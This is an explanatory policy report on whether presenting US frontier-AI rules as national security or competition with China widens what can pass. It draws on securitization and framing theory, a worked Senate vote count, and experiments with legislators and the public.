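# Framing AI rules as national security or competition with China

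## The claim and the terms it uses

Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, many of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some would make developers publish their safety plans, and others would make them test a model before release. People who want such rules can argue that the technology is dangerous in itself or that it treats people unfairly. They can also argue that enemies could use it against the country, or that the country must stay ahead of China. Since about 2023, some advocates have chosen the arguments about security and China because they expect more lawmakers to listen.

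The claim behind this framing is that a rule presented as national security or competition with China can pass when the same rule presented as safety or ethics cannot. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America put it bluntly in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration*, written between the 2024 election and the inauguration, advised safety groups to emphasize whatever their aims had in common with US security and economic interests.

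Some advocates say they have seen this framing work. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 post from AE Studio, a company that researches how to keep AI systems to their makers' intentions, described months of meetings with Republican lawmakers and staff in which talk of national security and technological supremacy "consistently resonated". This account comes from the people making the pitch, and no vote followed that could test it. They were pitching a large public and private research effort, and lawmakers who like that idea may still refuse a binding rule. AE Studio expected Republicans to reject safety measures that made AI less capable.

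Others think the approach worked only briefly. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025), recalled that in 2023, before lawmakers had formed their own views, advocates could appeal to conservatives with national security and to liberals with restraint of big technology companies. He imagined a "head of AI security" who goes to Congress and looks much like the "head of AI safety" it already knows. That person will need a better explanation of the difference than that security "sounds great to Republicans".

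### Four frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations and leaves others out. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, adds that people use frames to steer reasoning towards the solutions they prefer. The table gives four frames for AI, each with an invented sentence supporting the same rule, mandatory testing of frontier models before release.

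| Frame | How it presents AI | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A source of threats to the nation, such as cyberattacks, bioweapons or stolen models | "A hostile state could use a frontier model to shut down our power grid, so the government must test every model before release." |
| Competition | A contest with China in which the relative lead is what matters | "The world will buy the AI it trusts, so testing every frontier model before release will keep America ahead of China." |
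| Safety | Dangerous in itself, through accidents, misuse or loss of human control, whoever builds it | "Nobody can be sure that a frontier model will stay under human control, so its developer must test it before release." |
| Ethics | A cause of harms such as bias, loss of privacy and unfair treatment | "A frontier model can expose private data and treat people unfairly, so its developer must test for both before release." |

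The line between "safety" and "security" is blurry. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be faulty, like aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attack. (Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both.) A terrorist who builds a bioweapon with a chatbot's help fits under either term, so an advocate can present a rule meant to prevent this as a security measure instead of a safety measure without changing its text. An advocate can't do the same with a rule against biased hiring software.

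A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is an example of this framing. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department to evaluate, among other things, the risk of losing control of an AI system, which is a safety concern. When the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, they wrote of AI agents that could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

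Researchers sometimes define these frames differently. Schiff's ethics frame includes safety along with bias and human rights, though he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame rose later. His competition frame covers both the economic and the national-security threat of losing to China, so a finding about "competition" may be partly a finding about security. Much writing about AI also has no political frame at all. *Contending Frames* (2021), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that more than 95 percent of the media articles it examined described AI companies' activities without any of the four frames it was tracking.

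### Security and competition pull apart

Politicians often combine the national security argument with the argument about competition with China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote in May 2026 of a "dual mandate" to win the race with China while handling security challenges, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. But the two arguments follow different logic, and the difference is large for a rule that binds American developers.

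A security argument is about the harm a model could do in the wrong hands. That danger grows as American models become more capable, regardless of how capable Chinese models are, so a model built in California may need testing even if China is years behind. A competition argument is about how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. If testing slows American developers, it shrinks that lead, unless the benefits of testing make up for the delay, for instance by preventing theft or attracting customers. The table's sample sentence for competition relies on an extra premise of this kind, about trust, and an opponent can reject that premise while agreeing that the race matters.

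Opponents of AI rules have framed them as a matter of competition with China. The rule in the table closely resembles California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. A campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. In 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development, saying "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*. In May 2026, Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that if each nation drops its rules to gain an advantage, all of them become more vulnerable.

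Some on the right also defend the premise about trust. Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that only about a tenth of American businesses have adopted AI, that distrust holds the rest back, and that overriding state laws without any federal standards would make the distrust worse. The competition frame can therefore be used to argue for AI rules, though the more obvious inference is that a country in a race should not slow itself down with them.

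Security arguments have led the US government to restrict an American AI developer at least once. In June 2026 the Trump administration, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new models, barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The government used export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad and, in AI, usually target China's supply of chips. Framing AI rules as national security can therefore justify heavy constraints, but it also affects who applies them and how openly. Roll Call reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has defended her AI bill for placing oversight in the Commerce Department "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

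### Feasibility, and three ways to widen it

Feasibility here means the chance that a government adopts a proposed rule and then keeps it in force. It is the probability of adoption multiplied by the probability of survival given adoption. Suppose a president is 80 percent likely to sign an order and the order, if signed, is 30 percent likely to outlast the next change of government. Its feasibility is 24 percent. A statute with a 30 percent chance of passing and a 90 percent chance of surviving has a feasibility of 27 percent, although passing it looks much harder than getting the order signed.

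Political feasibility depends on more than popularity among lawmakers. Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast each had a bill on chip exports with broad support in both parties, yet neither had become law by late June 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Feasibility also changes with events. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* advises advocates to draft rules that have no chance of passing today, so that the rules are ready when an incident changes the political mood.

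People who say that a security or competition frame "widens" what is feasible may mean any of these:

- More votes for the same rule. Mandatory testing keeps its text, and lawmakers who would have opposed it as a safety measure support it.
- Votes for a weaker or different rule. Mandatory testing fails, and a voluntary programme, or one that covers only cyberattacks, passes in its place.
- Votes for a rule of another kind altogether. Testing goes nowhere, while limits on chip sales to China pass.

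Only more votes for the same rule would support the claim as stated. A narrower testing programme might still be worth having. Limits on chip sales may have merits of their own, but they don't require American developers to test anything. Talk of a race can even help pass measures that work against AI rules. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, says the narrative is "used to unlock" faster construction, government purchasing and preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter.

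Advocates of reframing do not always distinguish these outcomes. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* advised groups to change their wording and to drop proposals that ran against US security and economic interests. It predicted that chip registries and checks on chip buyers would do well and that treaties devoted purely to AI safety would fail. If a group followed this advice and won, it would have changed both its message and its request, so its success would be weak evidence that the new message helped.

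### How a US rule comes about

A federal law starts as a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate. Sponsors sometimes circulate a discussion draft first to collect objections. A committee with authority over the subject may examine and amend the bill, but most bills die because the committee never takes them up. Both chambers must then pass the same text. The House needs a simple majority, but the Senate requires 60 of its 100 votes for most legislation, as Solender notes. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by the end of it lapse.

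The Senate's 60-vote threshold explains much of the interest in frames. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026 (Viviani, *Democrats win House and Senate*, 2026), but *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (Scripps News, 2026) put their Senate majority at 51 to 49 or slightly better. From January 2027 they may need as many as nine Republicans to pass an AI bill. They will also need the signature of President Donald Trump, who in September 2026 called warnings about AI a "hoax".

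Members of Congress can avoid a separate vote on a measure by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) listed AI, Taiwan and supply chains among the main subjects of the 2027 proposals. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate's Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. An AI measure inside the NDAA does not need 60 votes of its own, though negotiators can remove it. A link to defence or China makes a measure easier to attach, so the framing may help an AI rule by getting it into the NDAA, even if it changes nobody's opinion.

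The president can also act alone through an executive order, which directs federal agencies within the limits of existing law. A president can issue an order quickly, but a successor can easily revoke it, as Trump did with President Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, but *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, notes that participation is voluntary.

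California, New York and Illinois also have laws for frontier developers. The three laws are similar, and an OpenAI executive told Axios that enough matching state laws would amount to a national standard. Bullock doubts that states have the staff and expertise for complex oversight, and he regards national security as a federal task. Federal agencies can fill in a statute's details by writing binding regulations, a process called rulemaking. Presenting frontier AI as a security matter may therefore strengthen the case for preempting state laws, including those already passed.

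The main dates up to December 2026 are these:

- Autumn 2016: Senate hearing on AI and foreign rivals
- 2017: China's national AI development plan
- 2021: report of the US National Security Commission on AI
- October 2022: US controls on chip exports to China
- November 2022: release of ChatGPT
- September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order
- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
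- July 2025: Trump's AI Action Plan
- January 2026: California's frontier-model law, SB 53, takes effect
- April 2026: Anthropic announces its Mythos model
- Early June 2026: order on voluntary review of frontier models
- June 12, 2026: export controls on Fable 5
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers
- December 2026: last full month of the outgoing Congress

### What each kind of evidence can show

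The claim is causal. It compares what happens to a rule under one frame with what would have happened to it in the same Congress under another, and nobody can observe both outcomes.

Theories of framing and securitization can explain how a frame might work and when to expect an effect, but not how large the effect is. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Experiments come closest to comparing frames directly, because researchers assign the frame at random and hold the rule constant. But these experiments usually measure a stated opinion or a click, in a setting without opposing lobbyists. Opinion polls measure how many people hold a view, such as being willing to trade safety for a lead over China, but a single poll cannot show what would change their minds.

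Speeches and documents show who used which frame and when. Schiff compared about five million public Twitter messages with 1,477 from members of Congress to see whether attention in one group preceded attention in the other, but he cautions that his methods can only suggest causes. A shift in official language may just as easily result from a change in policy as cause one. An example of such a shift is the 2025 renaming of the AI Safety Institute, which R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* linked to a greater emphasis on innovation.

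The legislative record shows whether rules were adopted, which is the outcome that matters, but it offers few cases and poor comparisons. Export controls and testing duties burden different groups, so the success of one and the failure of the other cannot be attributed to framing. A new danger can also win votes that a change in framing would not. Trahan, for example, wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos moved her to support the Great American AI Act. Executive action shows what a president will do on security grounds, but it is weak evidence about Congress because it doesn't require 60 votes in the Senate.

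Whether the frames speed up a race is a separate causal question. Researchers can use formal models to work out when rivals who fear losing will take less care, given assumptions about the rivals' aims and what they know of each other. They can then compare those assumptions with how the United States and China act, although each government also has domestic reasons for what it does.

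## Theories of how a frame changes what can pass

Four theories from political science and international relations give reasons why wording might affect which AI rules pass. According to securitization theory, leaders who persuade an audience that a threat is grave enough can act outside the usual rules. Research on emphasis framing concerns how people weigh considerations for and against a proposal. Work on the scope of conflict concerns which committees, agencies and groups take part in a decision. The external-threat hypothesis holds that a common enemy brings political parties together. A senator who warns that a hostile state could steal a frontier model might benefit from any of these effects, but they do not all favour the same rule.

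### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out the theory of securitization in *Security* (1998). They distinguished three ways a state can treat an issue. It can leave the issue alone, politicize it by debating it in public and settling it through ordinary laws and budgets, or securitize it. Securitizing an issue "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", as the book is quoted in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011).

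The process has four steps:

1. A speaker, usually a leader or an official, claims that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state.
2. The speaker argues that ordinary procedures cannot cope and asks for exceptional measures.
3. An audience accepts the claim. If it refuses, the attempt fails.
4. The government takes measures that the audience would not otherwise have tolerated, such as secrecy or the suspension of rights.

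Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* describes naming a threat as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like a promise or a bet. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of a migrant camp in Calais. Calling it "the Jungle" presents it as lawless and dangerous, which prepares listeners for a harsher response.

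The 1998 book lists three conditions that help a security claim succeed: the speaker follows the familiar form of a security argument, with a grave threat and a way out; the speaker has authority; and the threat resembles things people already fear. Stritzel (2007) found this account vague in places and not fully consistent. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq objected to the comparison with promises. A promise binds as soon as someone makes it in the proper form, but a security claim succeeds only if it persuades a particular audience in a particular context. Balzacq also separated moral support, which the public gives, from formal support, which comes from a body with the power to authorize the measure. For a US statute, that body is Congress, so a president who convinces most voters that frontier models endanger the country still lacks formal support until enough senators vote for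 the bill.

The theory fits some AI rules better than others. A testing law that goes through committee and wins 60 votes in the Senate is ordinary politics, even if its sponsors constantly cite cyberattacks, because they aren't asking for anything exceptional. An order that restricts a company overnight is much closer to what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had in mind. If the theory is right, security language should widen what a president can do alone more than what Congress will enact.

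The three scholars preferred desecuritization as a long-term aim, which means returning an issue from emergency treatment to normal bargaining, though they allowed that a particular situation might call for securitization. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" He was thinking partly of Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where governments could call almost any unwelcome change a security matter and then suppress it. He argued that leaders who decide what counts as a security matter can always use that label to take control of an issue. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* adds that an audience may find it hard to withdraw its consent, because a government that treats an issue as security can withhold the information people would need to change their minds.

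Among Wæver's examples, the environment is the closest parallel to AI. In the 1980s campaigners began to call pollution and climate change threats to security, and after 1989 military and strategic experts, with fewer enemies to focus on, took up the idea. The label appealed to them because it signals danger and puts an issue at the top of the list. But Wæver collected several warnings against using it. Security thinking developed around hostile states, while most environmental damage is unintentional. It favours central action by the state, which the political scientist Richard Moss thought unsuitable for most environmental problems. It also encourages people to look for a threat abroad and overlook what their own country contributes. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers count environmental costs in their ordinary accounts.

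These warnings apply unevenly to AI. The security label suits the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service, which has hostile intentions. But a developer can lose control of its own model without any hostile intent, and an audience that has learned to think of AI danger as foreign may pay less attention to that risk. The label can also alarm other governments. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for attack and lead others to take precautions too, until everyone is less safe.

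*When Is Securitization Morally Required?* argues, by contrast, that at some point exceptional measures against a threat become a duty, and that this point does not depend on what leaders believe about the threat. Someone who thinks frontier models could kill very large numbers of people might accept all the drawbacks Wæver describes and still want the national security label.

### Emphasis framing

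Most lawmakers who hear a security argument for an AI bill are not being asked to suspend the rules. They are deciding how to vote, and here the more useful theory comes from research on public opinion. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad a person thinks the proposal is on one consideration, such as protection from attack. Each *w* is the weight the person gives that consideration. An emphasis frame works by changing the weights.

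A hypothetical senator is considering a bill to require testing of frontier models. She rates it +5 for protecting the country and −5 for slowing American companies. If she gives protection a weight of 0.4 and speed a weight of 0.6, her attitude is 2 − 3 = −1, and she opposes the bill. After a month of hearings about cyberattacks, she still expects the bill to have the same effects, but the weights have swapped. Her attitude is now 3 − 2 = +1, and she supports it.

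Persuasion and new information change the ratings rather than the weights. If the senator learns that a new model can break into power stations, her +5 for protection may rise to +8. With the original weights, her attitude would then be 3.2 − 3 = +0.2, so she would support the bill without any new frame.

The theory also explains why a frame may sway some people and not others. The listener has to already understand the consideration it raises, think of it, and see it as relevant to the proposal. Security easily meets these conditions for a senator who has spent ten years on the Armed Services Committee, while bias in hiring software may not. As Schiff notes, Gilardi and colleagues found in 2021 that moral frames were less likely than concrete ones to predict the adoption of a policy, which would put an ethics frame at a disadvantage. A competition frame, though, leads people to give more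 weight to the country's lead over China. The senator in the example then gives more weight to speed and opposes testing more strongly.

### Scope of conflict and choice of venue

A frame can also matter without changing anybody's opinion. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight that draws a crowd. The outcome depends on how many bystanders join in and on which side, so the losing side has a reason to widen the fight and the winning side has a reason to keep it private. Much political argument is therefore about who should be involved in an issue.

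Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this into a theory of venues, the institutions with authority to decide an issue. Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. While most people saw it as a technical and patriotic project, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled it. As it came to look dangerous, other committees, courts and state governments claimed a role in the decisions. This gave opponents who could not win before the joint committee other places to succeed, and the industry lost its protected position.

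Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, apply these ideas to AI laws in American states. They write that how people define a problem affects which actors and institutions should have a say in it. They call a broader version of choosing a venue "subsystem shopping". AI touches many fields, each with its own experts, lobbies, habits and party disputes, so an advocate can attach an AI bill to the field where it will meet the least resistance. Research they cite found that local officials of both parties favoured using AI to plan for natural disasters, while state legislators divided by party over AI and consumer protection.

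An AI bill framed as an ethics issue involves civil rights groups, unions, consumer lawyers and state attorneys general. If it is framed as a security issue, it involves the armed services and intelligence committees, the Pentagon, and companies with government contracts. Many people in the first group have no security clearance and no regular contact with those committees. Schiff observes that national security specialists tend to have more status and better access to government than civil society groups do. Advocates who adopt the security frame may gain powerful allies and a smaller, less public fight, but they may have less influence over the result unless they are insiders themselves.

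### Why a frame also affects the instrument

Government bodies tend to use the tools they already have. Security agencies can require licences, classify information, vet staff and set conditions on government purchases. They don't usually compensate someone whose bank account was emptied by a criminal using an AI agent, or hear a complaint from a job applicant rejected by a hiring program. Courts, consumer regulators and civil rights agencies provide those remedies.

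Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger useful instructions for making a pathogen. A consumer protection committee might propose that the developer pay damages to anyone harmed. A judiciary committee might propose a new criminal offence. An intelligence committee is more likely to propose restricting who may use the model, with classified tests to decide which models are too dangerous. A developer would much prefer some of these proposals to others. When advocates change the frame to win votes, they may therefore also change the kind of rule proposed, even if nobody planned it.

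Classified testing may be the best way to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, because the testers need secrets that a consumer agency doesn't hold. But security agencies are poorly placed to handle harms that are common and individually small, and the secrecy of their tools makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a rule is working.

A frame tends to go with particular policy instruments, but sponsors can work against that tendency by writing the responsible agency into the bill, as Representative Lori Trahan did by choosing the Commerce Department. But even Commerce has a security role, since it issues export licences.

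### A common enemy

The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in *Folkways* (1906) that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside." Scholars of American foreign policy have developed this idea into the external-threat hypothesis, which holds that a threat from a foreign adversary reduces division between the parties. Its supporters point out that Democrats and Republicans cooperated more on foreign affairs during the Cold War, and that partisanship grew after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some expect the rise of China to bring the parties together again.

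A foreign threat could reduce partisan conflict through information or through identity. In the first case, politicians of both parties take an adversary's hostile act as evidence that the danger is real, and the opposition holds back its criticism and defers to the president because the president has the best intelligence. In the second, the threat reminds people that they are Americans as well as Democrats or Republicans, so they dislike the other party less. Either effect could follow a sudden crisis or build up over a long rivalry.

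The history alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the end of the Cold War coincided with other changes that drove the parties apart, including southern states' shift to the Republicans and new congressional rules that strengthened party discipline. Researchers have since tested the hypothesis more directly, using crisis records and experiments.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the effect would help AI rules less than advocates might hope. Through the information route, the parties come to agree about the adversary, but two senators who fully agree that China is dangerous can still disagree about whether a company in San Francisco should have to test its models. Agreement about China leads most directly to measures aimed at China, such as limits on chip sales. Deference to the president leads to executive action, and a president who opposes regulation can use that deference to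 block it. Only the identity route would make compromise on domestic AI rules easier, and it would have the same effect on other domestic issues, such as highways and taxes.

### A worked vote count

Suppose a Senate bill would require developers to test frontier models before release. Its sponsors present it as a safety measure and count 48 votes, 12 short of the 60 they need. They then rewrite their speeches around cyberattacks and stolen models, without changing the bill. Fourteen senators who worry about foreign hackers join them, but six earlier supporters leave because they do not want security officials overseeing software companies. The bill now has 56 votes, still four short.

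The sponsors are four votes short, so they make the testing voluntary. Six senators who had objected to a mandate now support the bill, no one withdraws support, and it passes with 62 votes. But it is a different bill, because a developer can release its model without testing it.

| Text | Frame | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Safety | 48 | Fails |
| Mandatory testing | Security | 56 | Fails |
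| Voluntary testing | Security | 62 | Passes |
| Voluntary testing | Safety | 54, if the same six senators come over | Fails |

The security frame gained a net eight votes, from 48 to 56, but mandatory testing still could not pass in that Congress. The frame did make it possible to pass voluntary testing, which fails when presented as safety but passes when presented as security, as the last row of the table indicates. An observer who saw only the speeches and the final count would probably say that the security frame had passed an AI testing bill, which is true of voluntary testing but not of the mandatory testing the sponsors set out to pass.

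The result depends heavily on how many votes a bill starts with. If the safety version had started with 52 votes, the same net gain of eight would have passed mandatory testing with 60. The losses matter too, and advocates can easily miss them. AE Studio's encouraging meetings were with Republicans, so it could learn about people like the fourteen who joined but not Democrats like the six who left.

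How much the sponsors gain from a voluntary programme depends on what follows it. The programme could train government testers and accustom companies to sharing their models, which would make a later mandate easier. It could equally let senators tell voters they have dealt with AI without passing a mandate.

### Strong interests and rival frames

The main objection is that frames have little effect once a bill threatens powerful interests. A developer that expects testing to delay its products will oppose a testing requirement whatever its sponsors call it, and it can pay people to read the text and explain to each senator what the requirement would cost. Opponents also have frames of their own, including the readily available warning about losing to China. In the weighted sum, the sponsors' frame raises the weight on protection while the opponents' frame raises the weight on speed. Chong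 and Druckman found in experiments that when people hear strong frames on both sides, the effects tend to cancel out.

Securitization theory offers little guidance about contests between rival arguments. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, criticized the theory for describing a process without a full causal account of how they compete. An advocate cannot use it to predict whether a warning about cyberattacks will beat a warning about China, or to explain why.

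Interests and party positions take time to settle. Jacobson and her co-authors surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some kinds that might have been controversial. AI had no established lobby, no obvious committee and no clear party line, so sponsors could choose definitions that did not provoke the usual reactions. Credible academics helped, because both parties would listen to them. The survey had a response rate of about 2 percent, and the case studies covered only laws that passed, so they cannot establish what separated successful bills from failed ones. But they show that legislators had room to treat AI in more than one way.

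According to Jacobson and colleagues, bipartisan openings narrowed as AI became attached to subjects already associated with one party, as lobbying grew more coordinated, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. This fits Anton Leicht's view that appeals to national security worked in 2023, but not for long. It also suggests that the objection has become stronger since then, at least for rules that impose real costs.

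A frame can also help a bill without persuading anyone. It can move the bill to a committee whose chair likes it, or give a senator who already wants to vote yes a reason that voters at home will accept. Because passing a bill in the Senate takes a fixed number of votes, a small effect is sometimes enough. These are good reasons to expect a security frame to have some effect, mostly on new issues, close votes and the choice of venue, but not to expect it to carry a costly mandate past an organized industry when the bill begins a dozen votes short.

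### Predictions

The theories lead to predictions that evidence could confirm or refute:

- If advocates present an identical rule as security, more people should support it than when they present it as safety or ethics. Experiments that find no difference would count against emphasis framing as a help to AI rules.
- The gain should shrink when people also hear that the rule will help China win. If it survives that reply undiminished, the objection about rival frames is weaker than it looks.
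- A competition frame should help rules that burden China, such as chip controls, and hurt rules that burden American developers. Binding domestic rules that pass mainly on arguments about beating China would refute this.
- Bills with a security frame should go more often to defence, intelligence and foreign affairs committees, and should rely more on licences, classified testing and government purchasing. If the tools are the same whatever the frame, the theory of venues adds little.
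- Security arguments should widen what presidents do by order more than what Congress enacts. A run of binding statutes, with little executive action, would count against this reading of securitization.
- After alarming news about China, Democrats and Republicans should move closer together on AI rules. A gap that stays the same or widens would count against the external-threat hypothesis, and agreement on China alone would not rescue it for domestic rules.
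- Reframing should work better while an issue is new than after parties and lobbies have taken sides.
- If the frame wins votes for the same rule, bills should keep their duties on the way to passage. If they pass only after sponsors make those duties voluntary or narrow, the frame has widened support for something else.

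## Experiments with legislators and the public

Experiments can test some of these predictions directly. Participants are randomly assigned a frame, so with enough people, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the frames. The ideal experiment on AI rules would show lawmakers the same bill, framed as a security measure for some and a safety measure for others, and record how they voted. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. One team wrote to legislators but did not ask them about a bill. Another asked the public about an AI arms race with China, and several more tested warnings about China that did not mention AI.

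### Emails to state legislators

The closest test dates from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and invite them to a webinar on AI that December.

The two researchers wrote six versions by combining three kinds of content with two frames. Some legislators received a narrative, a story about particular people or events. Others received expert information, with neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The frame stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. One narrative described the growing competition between the United States and China, and another described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because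 of facial recognition.

Schiff and Schiff then measured engagement, defined as clicking on the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending the webinar. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails and narratives raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. The increases are relative, so if 100 offices had engaged with the control emails, about 134 in an equally large group would have engaged with the narratives.

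The two frames did equally well, among Republicans as well as Democrats. If the word "China" reliably persuaded Republicans, the competition emails should have done better with them. AE Studio reported that talk of national security and technological supremacy resonated with Republicans. That is compatible with this result, because AE Studio had no comparison group that heard a different argument, and Republicans might have responded just as well to one.

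The finding of no difference is good evidence against a large effect of the competition frame on legislators' attention, but only weak evidence against a small one. Suppose that half of the 7,300 offices received each frame and that one office in ten clicked. Even if the frames were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one percentage point about one time in six. The experiment could therefore easily miss a real advantage of that size, though it would be very unlikely to miss one of five points.

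Engagement with the emails is also weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest because she wants to restrict facial recognition, or because she wants to defend the police who use it. In many offices, the person who clicked was probably an aide. Nobody had to take a public position or resist company lobbying to click a link or attend a webinar. The emails did not propose a rule, so the experiment cannot show whether the competition frame raises support for limits on chip sales and lowers it for testing requirements, as the theory predicts.

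The experiment also compared only two framings, competition and ethics. Advocates in 2026 more often have to choose between security and safety, for example between warning that hackers could misuse a model and warning that its developer could lose control of it. Schiff and Schiff did not test either argument in a separate email.

Legislators engaged more in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The second finding fits the idea that outreach works best while an issue is new, although it held for both frames. Jacobson and colleagues found that bipartisan openings have narrowed since then, so if the experiment were repeated today, Republicans and Democrats might respond to different emails.

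### Messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about China on 2,000 American adults and published the results in January 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. (GovAI is a research centre on AI governance.) Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three short news articles:

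- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- A war-risk article warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

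Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation included joint research and common safety standards for AI.

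On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and the articles mostly did not change their views. The exception was the war-risk article, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent but did not produce a matching rise in support for cooperation. The common-humanity article contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect, so the warning alone cannot explain the result. Musk may have been a more persuasive messenger than Hawking, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have weakened the warning.

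The nationalist article had no measurable effect, but the control group had also just read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore shows that repeating the competition frame adds little, but it cannot tell us how people would have answered without reading about the arms race.

Some evidence suggests that many Americans already saw China as a strong rival. In a separate part of the survey, GovAI asked people to rate AI research in either the United States or China, with the country chosen at random. About 46 percent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 percent said the same of Chinese research. About a quarter of the participants did not know. An advocate who tells Americans that China is a serious competitor may therefore be repeating what many of them already think.

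#### Why wanting to win did not rule out cooperation

Zhang and Dafoe also checked whether people saw investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05 on a scale from −1 to +1, so someone's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. A correlation near −1 would have meant that people who favoured one generally opposed the other, while a positive correlation would have meant that the same people tended to favour both. Either answer could account for only 0.25 percent of the variation in the other (the correlation squared).

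GovAI also reported the correlation for each group:

| What people read after the introduction | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | −0.06 |
| Nationalist article | −0.03 |
| War-risk article | −0.12 |
| Common-humanity article | −0.01 |

People who read the war-risk article were the most likely to treat the two policies as alternatives, but the link was weak even among them. With roughly 500 people in each group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

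A correlation near zero means that people who want to beat China are about as likely as others to support common safety standards, so an advocate of AI rules can ask the same audience for both. Among those who agreed with cooperation, 29 percent also agreed with more military investment. But persuading people that the race matters does not by itself make them want the standards, so the advocate still has to argue for those separately.

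In another experiment in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI should be "carefully managed", and for some participants they replaced "AI" with "robots" or "AI and robots". The wording made no significant difference. Overall, 82 percent of Americans agreed that AI and robots needed careful management, which may have left few people to persuade with better wording. Framing has more room to change opinions about a proposal that divides the audience, such as one with a visible drawback.

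### Whether a threat from China unites the parties

The security frame is attractive partly because a Senate bill needs votes from both parties. According to the external-threat hypothesis, a common enemy reduces partisan division, so warnings about China should make those votes easier to get. Myrick (2021) tested this hypothesis in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* using congressional speeches, presidential approval ratings and a survey experiment.

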